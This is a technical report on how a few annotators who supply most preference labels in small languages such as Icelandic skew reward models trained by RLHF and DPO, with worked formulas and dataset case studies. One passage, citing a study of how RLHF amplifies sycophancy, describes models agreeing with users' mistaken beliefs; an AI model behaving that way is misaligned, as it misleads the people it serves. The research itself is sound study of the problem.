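# When a few annotators supply most of a small language's preference labels

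## How preference labels train a model, and why a small language has few people to give them

Preference labels are people's judgements about which of two or more answers from a language model is better. AI companies use them late in training, after the model has learned to write by training on a very large body of text, to steer it towards the kind of answer people want. A company has a huge number of possible judges for English, but for a language with a few hundred thousand speakers it may find only a few dozen, and one or two of them may supply most of the labels.

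In an early case, the Icelandic language technology company Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers at the start of 2023 to help train OpenAI's GPT-4 in Icelandic grammar and culture. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes how a volunteer gave the model a prompt, chose the best of four completions, and edited it into an ideal answer, which was then used for further training. Miðeind had earlier tried training GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, but the model still could not produce grammatical Icelandic. OpenAI says the new method produces results with just 100 examples.

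That last figure is uncertain because OpenAI gives no measurement for it, and the comparison changes both the model and the volunteers' contribution. GPT-4 was already much stronger than GPT-3 before any volunteer worked on it. But if the figure is roughly right, a single keen volunteer could supply half of a useful dataset in a few evenings.

The published accounts don't show whether anything like that happened in Iceland. OpenAI's page gives the number of volunteers but no breakdown by person. *Head start for Icelandic*, the Ministry of Culture, Innovation and Higher Education's announcement of March 2023, adds only that the 40 had been at work for a few weeks. The Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs' *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024) mentions a specially selected Icelandic dataset that went into the model in November 2023, but it also gives no figures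 on who labelled what. The fullest later account, the same ministry's *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), presents the volunteers' round as a way to estimate how much effort a small language would need. By then OpenAI had received more than 4 billion words of Icelandic text, so the collaboration had moved on from a few people's judgements to text in bulk.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 several times, but Icelanders still use its models. *ChatGPT trónir á toppnum* (Sigurbjörnsdóttir, 2026) reported in October 2026 that ChatGPT is the most popular model among Icelanders who use AI in Icelandic. A habit that such a model learns in Icelandic therefore reaches many of these users.

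### From a choice to a score

After its first stage of training, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* illustrates this with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at that stage. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain. Developers use preference labels, among other means, to train such a model to answer the question and stop. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI names in its account of the Icelandic work.

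Preference training uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label showing which one an annotator preferred. In this report, an annotator is anyone who writes, compares, rates or edits texts used to train or test a model, and a labelling pool is all the annotators who work on one language in one project. One Icelandic task could yield several pairs. Choosing the best of four completions gives three, because the annotator preferred it to each of the others, but it doesn't show how the other three rank. The edited text could give a fourth pair, with the edited version ranked above the original, or it could serve as a model answer to imitate. OpenAI does not say how it used the edits. A dataset of 400 pairs may therefore come from 100 tasks, each judged by one person.

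From the pairs, developers train a reward model, a model that gives each answer a score. No annotator ever supplies a score. The training has to recover scores from the comparisons, and for that it needs a rule connecting the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and P(a over b) is the chance that a wins the comparison. If the scores are equal, that chance is 50%. It is about 73% if a scores one point higher than b, about 88% if a scores two points higher, and about 27% if a scores one point lower. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change any prediction.

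For each pair, the reward model scores both answers, the formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability for the annotator's choice, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to raise that probability. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, added up over all pairs. A pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two points, so the pairs that the model gets badly wrong change it most. Where labels conflict, the scores settle at a compromise. If annotators compare the same two answers many times and pick one of them three times out of four, the loss is lowest when that answer leads by about 1.1 points, the gap at which the formula gives 75%.

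After that, the reward model stands in for the annotators. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A reward model trained on a few hundred or a few thousand annotated answers can score millions that no annotator has read.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches a similar end without a separate reward model, and Icelandic researchers have taken an interest in it too: *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025)

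 describes it alongside RLHF. DPO trains the language model on the preference pairs directly. In place of r(a) it puts β · log(π(a)/π₀(a)), where π(a) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer a, π₀(a) is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives to it, and β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to that copy. The rest of the loss is the same. Suppose the model has come to find the chosen answer twice as probable as the copy does, and the rejected answer half as probable. With β at 0.1 the gap is then 0.14, and the formula gives the annotator's choice only about 53%, so the training goes on pushing.

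Both losses take in a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but have no term for who gave the label. The usual practice is a pooled fit, which means training on all the labels together with no record of who gave which. A thousand labels from one person then count the same as one label each from a thousand people. A preference probability of 75% could mean either that three in four speakers prefer a or that one undecided person picks it three times in four. The first reading is at least plausible when the labelling pool is large and mixed, but only the second has any support when there is a single annotator. The reward model's scores look the same in both cases.

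### Taste, error and shortcut

Every annotator sometimes disagrees with a language's other speakers, and most of this disagreement does little harm. Someone who clicks the wrong button once in fifty tasks adds random errors that don't favor any particular kind of response. The harm comes mainly from the annotator effect, the part of a person's labels that differs systematically from what speakers in general would choose. This effect can have quite different causes.

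An annotator's choices may reflect a real preference rather than a mistake. Iceland has a government department that coins native terms for new things so that speakers need not borrow foreign ones. OpenAI gives the example of *tölva*, the word for computer, which means "number prophetess". An annotator who cares about this tradition might always choose an answer that calls email *tölvupóstur*, built on *tölva*, over an equally good one that uses the colloquial borrowing *ímeil*. Many Icelanders would agree, but many others would find the borrowing more natural in a casual message.

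An error is a label given by mistake or after misreading an instruction. In an example on OpenAI's page, GPT-4 correctly answers that Icelandic babies commonly nap outside in a pram, but it gives several adjectives the wrong endings. If the instructions told annotators to choose the most accurate completion and leave the grammar for the editing step, an annotator who missed the second part would reject this answer in favour of a less accurate one with correct endings. They would do the same on every similar task, and their labels would record a preference they do not hold.

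Reading four completions closely is tiring in a language the model still writes badly, and the obvious shortcut is to always choose the longest. Length is visible at a glance and often goes with a fuller answer, so this rule will be right often enough that annotators will feel they are using judgement.

Tastes, errors and shortcuts need different remedies. A taste belongs in the data in proportion to how many speakers share it, while an error should be removed. It is harder to decide what to do about a shortcut, because some of the labels it produces are correct by luck. The label alone also does not show which of the three caused it. An annotator who keeps choosing long answers may like detail, may have misunderstood the word "complete" in the instructions, or may just want to finish.

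### Why so few people do the labelling

Small languages usually have enough speakers to label preferences, but too few of them have the skill and time and are willing to do the work. Iceland has roughly 370,000 citizens, and 40 volunteers are about one in 9,000 of them.

*The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) gives the most developed account of the shortage. The paradox is that the technical capacity to build language models has outgrown the supply of people able to judge them properly, partly because judging has become harder. Simple automatic scores could roughly measure how well older systems did their narrower tasks. An open-ended answer needs a judge who can assess fluency, facts, safety and cultural fit together, and literacy in the language is not enough. The judge of the pram answer, for example, has to know how Icelandic adjectives agree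 and how Icelandic parents look after their babies.

Much of this labour is also unpaid, as Marivate notes, and volunteers tire and drop out of long campaigns. Marivate worries that dropout leaves some languages with thinner coverage than others. It seems likely to have a similar effect within a single language, since the remaining labels fall to the annotators who stay.

Annotators who stay are often academics. Marivate reports that by 2022 critics were already worried about how much annotation depended on a small pool of multilingual academics. From 2014 to 2018, teams sometimes had only one annotator per language, and researchers reported agreement between annotators inconsistently. Academics are also not a representative sample of speakers. A university linguist, for example, may well have firmer views on loanwords than a fisherman does. Marivate warns that global volunteer campaigns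 risk a different skew, by drawing too heavily on emigrants and on people who are already well connected online. The Aya Dataset, a volunteer collection in 65 languages, is one dataset where annotators' shares of the work can be counted.

How far does this account carry over to preference labels? Marivate's survey is a narrative review of selected works, most of its evidence is African, and its subject is evaluation rather than training. The last point worries me least

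Comparing two answers takes the same skills whether the result goes into a test or a training set. Geography matters more, because few of Africa's 2,144 languages have anything like Iceland's public support. Marivate counts 64 African languages in a major benchmark and 20 that a regional language model covers.

Yet Iceland ran short of people too. Between 2018 and 2022 its government spent about 1.7 billion krónur directly on language technology and roughly 540 million more through a research fund. In 2024 the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs still noted how few people work in the field. Almannarómur, the non-profit that ran the programme, had one employee working on it. Iceland is rich and its president personally took up the cause, but it ended up with 40 volunteers, so a language without a state behind it will probably have fewer.

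Forty people can share the work evenly, so having few annotators does not by itself make a dataset lopsided. Anyone who builds or judges a dataset therefore has to start by counting how many labels each person supplied. They then need to work out how one person's taste becomes the learned reward, test whether a trained model has learned its annotators' individual preferences, and distinguish taste from errors and shortcuts. The next step is to address the problem by collecting labels differently when annotators are few and correcting for a dominant annotator in training. Finally, they need to evaluate the model, report whose preferences it learned, and separate what the evidence supports from what remains unsettled.

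## Counting who supplied the labels

The number of annotators is a poor guide to whose judgement went into a dataset, and few projects publish how many labels each person supplied. The best-documented exception is the Aya Dataset, built by a volunteer community around the AI company Cohere.

### The Aya Dataset

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a year-long project that 2,997 people in 119 countries signed up for and that produced 204,114 items in 65 languages. Each item is a prompt with an answer for a model to imitate. The dataset has no preference pairs, so it is only indirect evidence of how preference annotators would divide their work. The tasks were still similar to preference annotation, as volunteers wrote prompts and answers, edited existing ones, and rated one another's edits.

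The median language had 15 annotators. The mean was 24.75 because a few languages had many more. English had 130, 95 of whom were writing in a second language. In 12 of the languages, five people or fewer wrote everything. Zulu and Sindhi each had only one annotator, though both languages have more than ten million speakers.

This isn't apparent from the project's headline totals. Dividing 2,997 people among 65 languages suggests 46 per language, three times the true median. Many who signed up evidently have nothing in the release, since a mean of 24.75 annotators per language comes to about 1,600 people, or fewer if some wrote in two languages. Item counts are no better a guide. They range from 79 for Kurdish to 14,597 for Malagasy, but Singh and colleagues found no direct correlation between a language's number of annotators and its number of items.

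Singh and colleagues give two reasons why the work was divided so unevenly. Some languages attracted few volunteers despite a lot of outreach, and the project set no quotas, so people did as much or as little as they liked.

Recruitment depended on local circumstances. The project had 84 "language ambassadors", native speakers who found and encouraged volunteers, but some languages had several and others had none. At first people could sign in only through Discord, a chat platform little used in some countries, and registrations from several new countries jumped once people could also use Google accounts. Burmese started with 35 motivated volunteers, who withdrew when civil war broke out. The Armenian ambassador also left because of a conflict. Europe had 42 of the 101 languages the organisers first planned to cover, but all regions outside Asia and Africa combined supplied only 13.8% of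 contributions.

Most volunteers also stopped early. On average they contributed on five days, mostly soon after joining, while a small group kept going for much longer. That difference is enough to skew contributions heavily, even if everyone works at the same speed. At ten items a day, someone who contributes for five days writes 50 items, and someone who contributes for 100 days writes 1,000.

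The organisers encouraged the second kind of volunteer. An original item earned two points and an edited one up to three, and a leaderboard ranked people by day, by week and overall, with a separate ranking for each language. A bot announced each day's ten highest scorers. Volunteers received certificates and project clothing at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 contributions. The average language in the finished dataset has only about 3,100 items, fewer than the number of contributions needed to reach the last of these targets.

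Halfway through, the project brought in a score that took quality into account:

score = max(0, Q − 3) × edits + (share of thumbs-up) × original items

Q is the average mark out of five that other volunteers gave a person's edits. Poor work now earned little, but a highly rated annotator could still double their score by doubling their output. The volume of contributions and the length of answers rose after the change. The competition plausibly also widened the gaps between annotators, but there is no direct test of that, and quotas or a larger pool might have mattered more.

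For quality control, the project relied on peer review, in which volunteers checked the work of others in their language. But in Zulu and Sindhi one person did all the writing and all the editing, so no one else's edits could correct that person's habits. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that individual annotators have a disproportionate influence on some languages, and warn that a dominant contributor's opinions or priorities may shape what a language's data are about. Their example is French, where annotators might write a lot about the food and history of France and little about Québec, Togo or Senegal.

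### Power users and prolific workers

Preference data can be just as lopsided. Volunteers for OpenAssistant wrote conversations and ranked alternative replies, so the project's rankings can train a reward model directly. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) count over 13,500 volunteers, 161,443 messages and 35 languages in *OpenAssistant Conversations*. The volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks, an average of about 46 each, but a few "power users" supplied a significant proportion of the dataset.

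The plot behind that remark combines all 35 languages, so it is of little use to someone building a model for one of the smaller ones. English and Spanish dominate the messages, and Spanish does so because well-known people in the Spanish machine learning community publicised the project. A language without that publicity could easily have had only two or three regular contributors without changing the overall plot much.

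OpenAssistant had points and leaderboards too, and part of the reward for writing a reply came later, when other users ranked it highly. A volunteer who wanted points therefore had a reason to learn what the regular rankers liked. The project used a voting method to merge several people's rankings of each set of replies. This protects a single item from one careless judge, but if the same few people rank most of the items, the merged rankings still reflect those people's preferences. Kilcher and colleagues expect the dataset to over-represent the values and interests of its most engaged users.

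A few people can supply most of the data among paid workers as well as among volunteers with a leaderboard, even in English, where there is no shortage of people to hire. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe data from paid workers whom the AI company Anthropic recruited mainly in the United States. When they assessed these workers, they found that roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. They looked at how well those people wrote and kept a list of good ones, with whom they worked for the rest of the project.

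That figure applies to the time of selection. The workforce changed later, so the share in the finished dataset of some 160,000 comparisons may differ. The figure is also easy to confuse with another 80% in the same paper. Anthropic recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, and the Mechanical Turk workers together produced about 80% of the data. This second figure is the share from one recruitment channel and doesn't show how much any one person contributed.

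Anthropic's list of regular workers eventually had about 30 names, roughly half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. In a typical week, the Mechanical Turk half supplied 80–85% of the regular workers' comparisons, at least four times as many as the Upwork half. A likely cause is that the Mechanical Turk workers opted in to more tasks and were paid per task, while the Upwork workers were paid by the hour and had less reason to hurry.

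Even the number of annotators in this dataset can be misreported. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which compares several preference datasets, lists 115 annotators for Anthropic's. But 115 is also the number of occasional workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey, and another 28 from the regular list answered it too, so the figure looks like a count of survey replies. For OpenAI's comparable early project, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a team of about 40 contractors, coincidentally the same size as Iceland's, but that number doesn't show how the work was divided either.

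So a few annotators can supply most of the labels even when a language has plenty of speakers. This happens wherever people choose how much to do and nobody sets a limit. Annotators are harder to replace in a small language, though. Anthropic could have hired 20 other people if it had disliked the first 20, but a project with one Zulu volunteer may wait a long time for a second.

### What newer datasets publish

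Some recent multilingual datasets make it easier to count who supplied the labels. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The release links each label to an annotator, so anyone can calculate each person's share within a language. Across the whole dataset, the median annotator made 67 comparisons and the mean is 65. This suggests that a few people did not dominate overall, because they would usually pull the mean far above the median. But the languages are English, Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi, and the project paid at least $28 an hour, so it shows what a well-funded project can do in languages with many speakers.

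A bigger headcount can be less informative. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, but that total includes everyone who compared answers about English essays and Python code. The multilingual part of the dataset has 8,063 samples in 13 languages, and Indonesian makes up 2.1% of it, or about 170 samples. At least three people judged each sample independently, which is good practice but guarantees only three annotators per language, since the same three could have judged all the Indonesian samples.

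*CARE* (2025), a dataset of preferences on cultural questions in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, mentions five Japanese annotators who had jobs and had lived abroad. Japanese has over a hundred million speakers, but a specialised project may still rely on a few of them.

*compar:IA* (2026) describes a plan to extend the French government's public arena, where visitors compare answers from language models, to under-represented European languages, with tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each. It also suggests optional questions about broad user categories and familiarity with AI. The answers would help describe the voters but would not show whether one person had cast a third of the votes. To find that out, the arena would need to give each voter a stable pseudonym.

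For *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages*, Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues (2025) gathered more than a million individual ratings of translations from English and Hindi into 13 Indian languages, including Sindhi. They recruited professionals and freelancers, tested their reading comprehension, and list how many passed and took part for each language pair. These counts are more useful than one total for the whole project, but they do not show how evenly the raters shared the work.

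### Two measures of concentration

Suppose seven people label 5,000 preference pairs in one language. Annotator A supplies 3,000 labels, B supplies 750, and C, D, E, F and G supply 250 each.

| Annotator | Labels | Share | Squared share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 0.60 | 0.3600 |
| B | 750 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| C to G, each | 250 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| All seven | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.3950 |

The simplest measure is the top-k share, the fraction of labels that come from the k most active annotators. Here the top-1 share is 60%, the top-2 share 75% and the top-5 share 90%. Singh and colleagues plot this measure for every Aya language with k from one to five. Its weakness is that the result depends on the choice of k. A top-5 share of 90% could mean that five annotators each supplied 18% of the labels or, as here, that one supplied 60% and the other four supplied 30% between them.

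The effective number of annotators avoids that choice. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … ) = 1 / 0.395 ≈ 2.5

If all seven had contributed equally, each squared share would be 1/49, the sum would be 1/7, and the effective number would be seven. With the actual shares, the dataset is about as concentrated as one split equally between two or three people. The sum is also the probability, here 39.5%, that two labels drawn at random with replacement came from the same person. Economists use the same sum to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

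Squaring makes the measure hard to inflate by adding people who contribute very little. If 100 more people join the project and give one label each, the headcount rises from 7 to 107, but the effective number rises only from 2.5 to 2.6.

Someone judging another team's dataset often has only a top-k share to go on, but that share still limits how high the effective number can be. If k people supplied a fraction T of the labels, the effective number cannot exceed k/T². It reaches that limit only when those k people contributed equally and a very large number of others supplied the rest. For the group that Bai and colleagues identified, k is 20 and T is 0.8, so the effective number was at most 31, however many others took part. For the 12 Aya languages with five or fewer authors, it is at most five. The top-1 share also sets a minimum, because the effective number is never below one divided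 by that share. A's top-1 share of 60% therefore places the effective number between 1.7 and 2.8 without any other data.

### Prompts, answers, comparisons and reviews

All this depends on what counts as a contribution, since several jobs influence the model in different ways. One person may write the prompts, which determine the subjects the data cover, and another may write the answers, which set the range of styles an annotator can choose from. A third may make the comparisons, which record the preference itself, and a fourth may decide which comparisons to keep.

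Projects divide these jobs very differently. Anthropic's workers held a conversation with the model and picked the better reply at each turn, so a prolific worker dominated the topics as well as the preferences. In Wang and colleagues' dataset, the prompts came from conversations that people had shared online, 17 language models wrote the answers, and the annotators only compared them. A dominant annotator could therefore have skewed which answers were preferred, but not which topics were covered.

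A single total would hide such differences. In the seven-person example, suppose that A also wrote every prompt, and that G, who supplied 5% of the labels, reviewed all 5,000 and could reject any of them. The effective number would be 2.5 for comparisons but 1 each for prompts and reviews. Builders should therefore count prompts, answers, comparisons and reviews separately for each language.

A's share also depends on whether we count pairs or decisions. If A made best-of-four choices, which yield three pairs each, A's 3,000 labels came from only 1,000 decisions. If the other six compared two answers at a time, A made a third of all the decisions but supplied 60% of the training pairs. The pooled fit is trained on pairs, so they are the right basis for measuring A's weight in training. Decisions are a better guide to how much independent judgement the data contain, but Bai and colleagues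 report that a typical conversation yielded about four comparisons, and an annotator probably does not judge each turn afresh.

Finally, the count should describe the data the model trains on, after any filtering. Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgements of each sample that agreed best. This removes careless work, but it will also remove more labels from an annotator with unusual taste than from one who thinks like the majority. Counts made before filtering would then overstate that annotator's share of the training data.

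### Why more labels from the same people hardly help

The effective number also determines how far a builder can trust the data as an estimate of what speakers want. In the earlier choice between the native *tölvupóstur* and the borrowed *ímeil*, suppose the builder wants to know how often Icelanders, averaged over all speakers, would prefer the answer with the native word. The builder estimates this true rate, μ, as the fraction of labels that favour the native word.

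Each annotator i has a personal rate pᵢ, which may be well above or below μ, and supplies a share sᵢ of the N labels. In a finite number of labels, the observed fraction for that person will differ from pᵢ by some chance error eᵢ. The estimate averages the observed fractions, weighted by share, so its total error is

estimate − μ = Σ sᵢ(pᵢ − μ) + Σ sᵢeᵢ

The first sum arises because annotators differ from speakers in general, and the second because no annotator is perfectly consistent from one label to the next. The typical size of the error can be calculated from the variance of each sum. If the annotators are independent, their variances add, each multiplied by the square of that annotator's share. If τ is the standard deviation of personal rates among speakers, the first sum therefore has variance τ² × Σsᵢ².

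For the second sum, annotator i supplies sᵢN labels, and the observed fraction has a chance variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(sᵢN). Multiplying by sᵢ² leaves sᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25 and the shares add up to one, the total is at most 0.25/N. Altogether:

variance = (variance between people × sum of squared shares) + ordinary sampling noise

The number of labels, N, appears only in the second part.

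Suppose, for illustration, that τ is 0.25. This would hold if half of all speakers chose the native word a quarter of the time and the other half chose it three quarters of the time. With the seven annotators, the first part contributes a typical error of 0.25 × √0.395 = 0.157, or nearly 16 percentage points. The second part contributes at most √(0.25/5,000) = 0.007. If speakers are actually evenly divided, a result of 35% or 65% would be quite ordinary.

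| Who labels | Labels | Error from differences between people | Error from sampling noise, at most | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven, A dominant | 500 | 0.157 | 0.022 | 0.159 |
| The seven, A dominant | 5,000 | 0.157 | 0.007 | 0.157 |
| The seven, A dominant | 50,000 | 0.157 | 0.002 | 0.157 |
| Seven people equally | 5,000 | 0.094 | 0.007 | 0.095 |
| Forty people equally | 400 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.047 |

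Collecting ten times as many labels from the same seven people, in the same proportions, makes no visible difference, and losing nine tenths of the labels does hardly any harm. Forty people with ten labels each get more than three times closer to the truth than the seven do with 5,000. If speakers are evenly divided, the 5,000 labels are about as informative as ten labels from ten different speakers.

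A builder who overlooks this will be badly overconfident, because the usual polling formula treats all 5,000 labels as independent and gives an error of 0.7 points, less than a twentieth of the actual error.

Concentration is more harmful for some kinds of judgement than others, because the first part of the error depends on how much speakers differ. Hardly any Icelander prefers wrong adjective endings, so τ for that choice might be 0.05, and the same seven people would then give an error of about three points. One careful person can supply most of the labels on such questions without distorting the result much. The same person's labels may be misleading on loanwords, formality or humour, where speakers probably differ much more. Extra labels from A also have uses that this calculation leaves out, such as covering new subjects, but they give no more information about anyone else.

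### The assumption of a random draw

The formula treats annotators as a random sample of a language's speakers, but real labelling pools are not random. In a survey of 270 OpenAssistant contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. More than two thirds of those who signed up for Aya were between 18 and 35. The annotators that *CARE* describes were either people who had lived abroad or international students. Marivate's academics and well-connected emigrants would skew a pool in similar ways.

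If young, mobile, highly educated speakers lean towards one answer, the whole pool will lean the same way, and adding more labels or more people of the same kind will not correct it. This adds a third term to the expected squared error, the square of the shared lean. With a lean of ten points, the combined error for the seven annotators rises from 0.157 to 0.186. For the 40 people with ten labels each, it more than doubles, from 0.047 to 0.110. The larger pool still has the smaller error, but most of that error now comes from who was willing to join.

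Community Alignment includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Recruiting a balanced pool in this way may represent speakers better than a random draw of the same size. This is hard to do with seven people, and harder still when one of them, A, supplies 60% of the labels, because most of the labels then come from a person of one age and one home town.

Annotators may also influence one another, but the formula assumes they are independent. Anthropic's regular workers discussed difficult cases with the researchers every day in a shared chat channel, and Aya held joint writing sessions for particular languages. Such discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but it also makes people's judgements more alike. If the personal rates of any two annotators have a correlation of 0.2, the effective sum of squared shares in the formula rises from 0.395 to 0.516, and the seven-person error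 rises from 0.157 to 0.180.

The formula also assumes that how much people contribute is unrelated to what they prefer. This seems doubtful for volunteers, because someone who gives months of evenings to a language usually cares about some particular aspect of it. Aya's ambassador for Telugu told a newspaper that the team had included as many *Sathakams*, a traditional form of poetry, as it could find. Many Telugu speakers may be glad of that, but a random sample of speakers would be unlikely to include so many poems, and the people who added them were likely to take on a growing share of the work.

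## How one person's taste becomes the learned reward

When a reward model is fitted to pooled labels, each annotator's influence is proportional to their share of the labels. If one person supplies most of them, the model can learn that person's taste even when every other annotator disagrees with it. Later training can then turn a modest preference in the scores into a nearly fixed rule. A builder can estimate the size of both effects from the training formulas before training anything.

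### What the pooled fit learns

In some preference pairs, the two answers are identical except that one calls email *tölvupóstur*, the coined word, and the other calls it *ímeil*, the borrowed one. If the reward model treats this difference the same way in every such pair, fitting it to these pairs requires estimating only one number, the score gap g = r(coined) − r(borrowed).

Annotator i supplies a share sᵢ of these labels and picks the coined word with probability pᵢ. Write σ(g) for 1/(1 + exp(−g)), the Bradley–Terry chance that the coined word wins. Since each label adds the negative logarithm of its probability to the loss, the average loss per label is

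loss = −[P log σ(g) + (1 − P) log(1 − σ(g))], where P = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + …

The individual annotators have dropped out of the formula. Only P remains, the average preference weighted by label share, and two pools with the same P produce the same gap. The slope of the loss with respect to g is σ(g) − P, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) equals P. Solving for g gives

g = log(P / (1 − P))

This is the log-odds of the share-weighted average preference.

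In the seven-person example, annotator A supplies 60% of the labels. Suppose A picks the coined word in 90% of these pairs and each of the other six picks it in 30%. Then P = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the gap is log(0.66/0.34) ≈ +0.66. If all seven annotators counted equally, P would be (0.9 + 6 × 0.3)/7 ≈ 0.386 and the gap would be about −0.47. Six of the seven annotators usually choose the borrowed word, yet the reward model scores the coined word higher.

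With these preferences, the learned reward favours the coined word once A's share of the labels passes one third. When A supplies 60%, the pooled labels would still favour the coined word by 54% to 46% even if the other six annotators chose the borrowed word every time. A could raise the pooled preference from 66% to 72% by choosing the coined word every time instead of nine times in ten. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) points out that pooled training can give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences in this way, and the reason is strongest for whoever supplies the most labels.

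Siththaranjan and colleagues call an annotator's identity "hidden context" because it affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. They also prove that when many answers compete, the pooled fit ranks them by Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats a randomly chosen rival. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that extends the calculation above. The slope of the loss with respect to an answer's score depends on the difference between the answer's predicted and actual win rates, averaged over all rivals. At the lowest loss the two averages match, so an answer with a higher actual win rate gets a higher score.

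Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to rank broadly acceptable answers above polarising ones. Much of that protection is lost when one annotator supplies most of the labels. If A, one of seven annotators, supplies 60% of the comparisons, an answer that A always picks and nobody else ever does wins 60% of the time. It therefore outranks an answer that all seven pick 55% of the time.

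The labels also record how often people prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms poorer students. A's share of the labels could do similar damage if, for example, A found advice for recent immigrants tedious.

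All of this requires A's taste to differ from the others'. If A also picked the coined word in 30% of pairs, P would be 0.30 whatever A's share was. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a measure averaged over 44 cases in two ways, first counting every pair equally and then counting every annotator equally. The results differed by less than one point in each category, so prolific annotators made almost no difference there. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard model for pooled labels assumes all annotators share one underlying preference mechanism, and that ignoring real differences between them can bias the reward.

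A's share of the whole dataset may also be the wrong share to use, because pairs in which both answers say *tölvupóstur*, or neither mentions email, don't affect the gap between the two words. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes the same point about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Only "mixed pairs", which set an agreeing answer against a correcting one, can create a score gap between the two kinds of answer. With A's overall share still at 60%, the gap would be +1.66 if A labelled 90% of the pairs that differ in the word for email, and −0.32 if A labelled 20% of them.

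### From a small gap to a near-certain choice

A score gap of 0.66 means that the next label from this pool will favour the coined word about two times in three. The language model learns to use the coined word more often than that, because its training rewards it for choosing the higher-scoring answer.

Suppose the model in training writes the coined word with probability q, and the frozen copy from before training uses each word half the time. As far as this choice is concerned, training maximises

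q·g − β[q log(q/0.5) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/0.5)]

The first term is the average gain in score from using the coined word. The bracket is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far the model has drifted from the copy, and β sets the size of the penalty. The slope with respect to q is g − β log(q/(1 − q)), which is zero where

q / (1 − q) = exp(g/β)

With g = 0.66 and β = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 760, so at this optimum the model writes *tölvupóstur* that many times for every *ímeil*. If the annotators had been weighted equally, the same training would have favoured *ímeil* by 105 to 1.

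If the copy does not use the two words equally, the result is the copy's own odds multiplied by exp(g/β). Since exp(g) equals P/(1 − P), the training raises the pool's odds to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this for reinforcement learning from human feedback and for DPO, which have the same optimum. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent lies between 10 and 100. In their own example, 80% of people prefer one answer, and with β at 0.1 the tuned model gives it 99.9999% of the time. (Halpern and colleagues and Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this constant, so in their papers a larger β means more drift.)

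One case Slocum and colleagues discuss is a choice between synonyms. A person with no strong preference between two words will choose each about equally often, but a model at the optimum will use one of them nearly all the time. If one annotator supplies most of the labels, that annotator's mild habit can decide which word the model uses.

Only A's share of the labels varies in the table. Everyone's preferences stay fixed, β is 0.1, and the copy uses both words equally.

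| A's share | Pooled preference for the coined word | Score gap | Use of the coined word after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seventh (all equal) | 38.6% | −0.47 | 0.9% |
| 25% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| One third | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% | 54% | +0.16 | 83% |
| 60% | 66% | +0.66 | 99.9% |

The tuned model's behaviour changes most near the point where the sign flips. Raising A's share from 25% to 40% moves the pooled preference by only nine percentage points, but the model goes from using the coined word about one time in eight to five times in six. Raising the share further changes little that a user would notice.

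The 760 to 1 figure is still an upper-end illustration. It assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, but developers have limited computing power and usually stop earlier. It also assumes that the reward model has learned the full gap, which would take many labelled pairs that differ in this one word. If the reward model learned half the gap, the odds would be about 28 to 1, and if it learned a quarter, about 5 to 1. Shapira and colleagues make similar assumptions and warn that finite data and imperfect training could change the amount of amplification.

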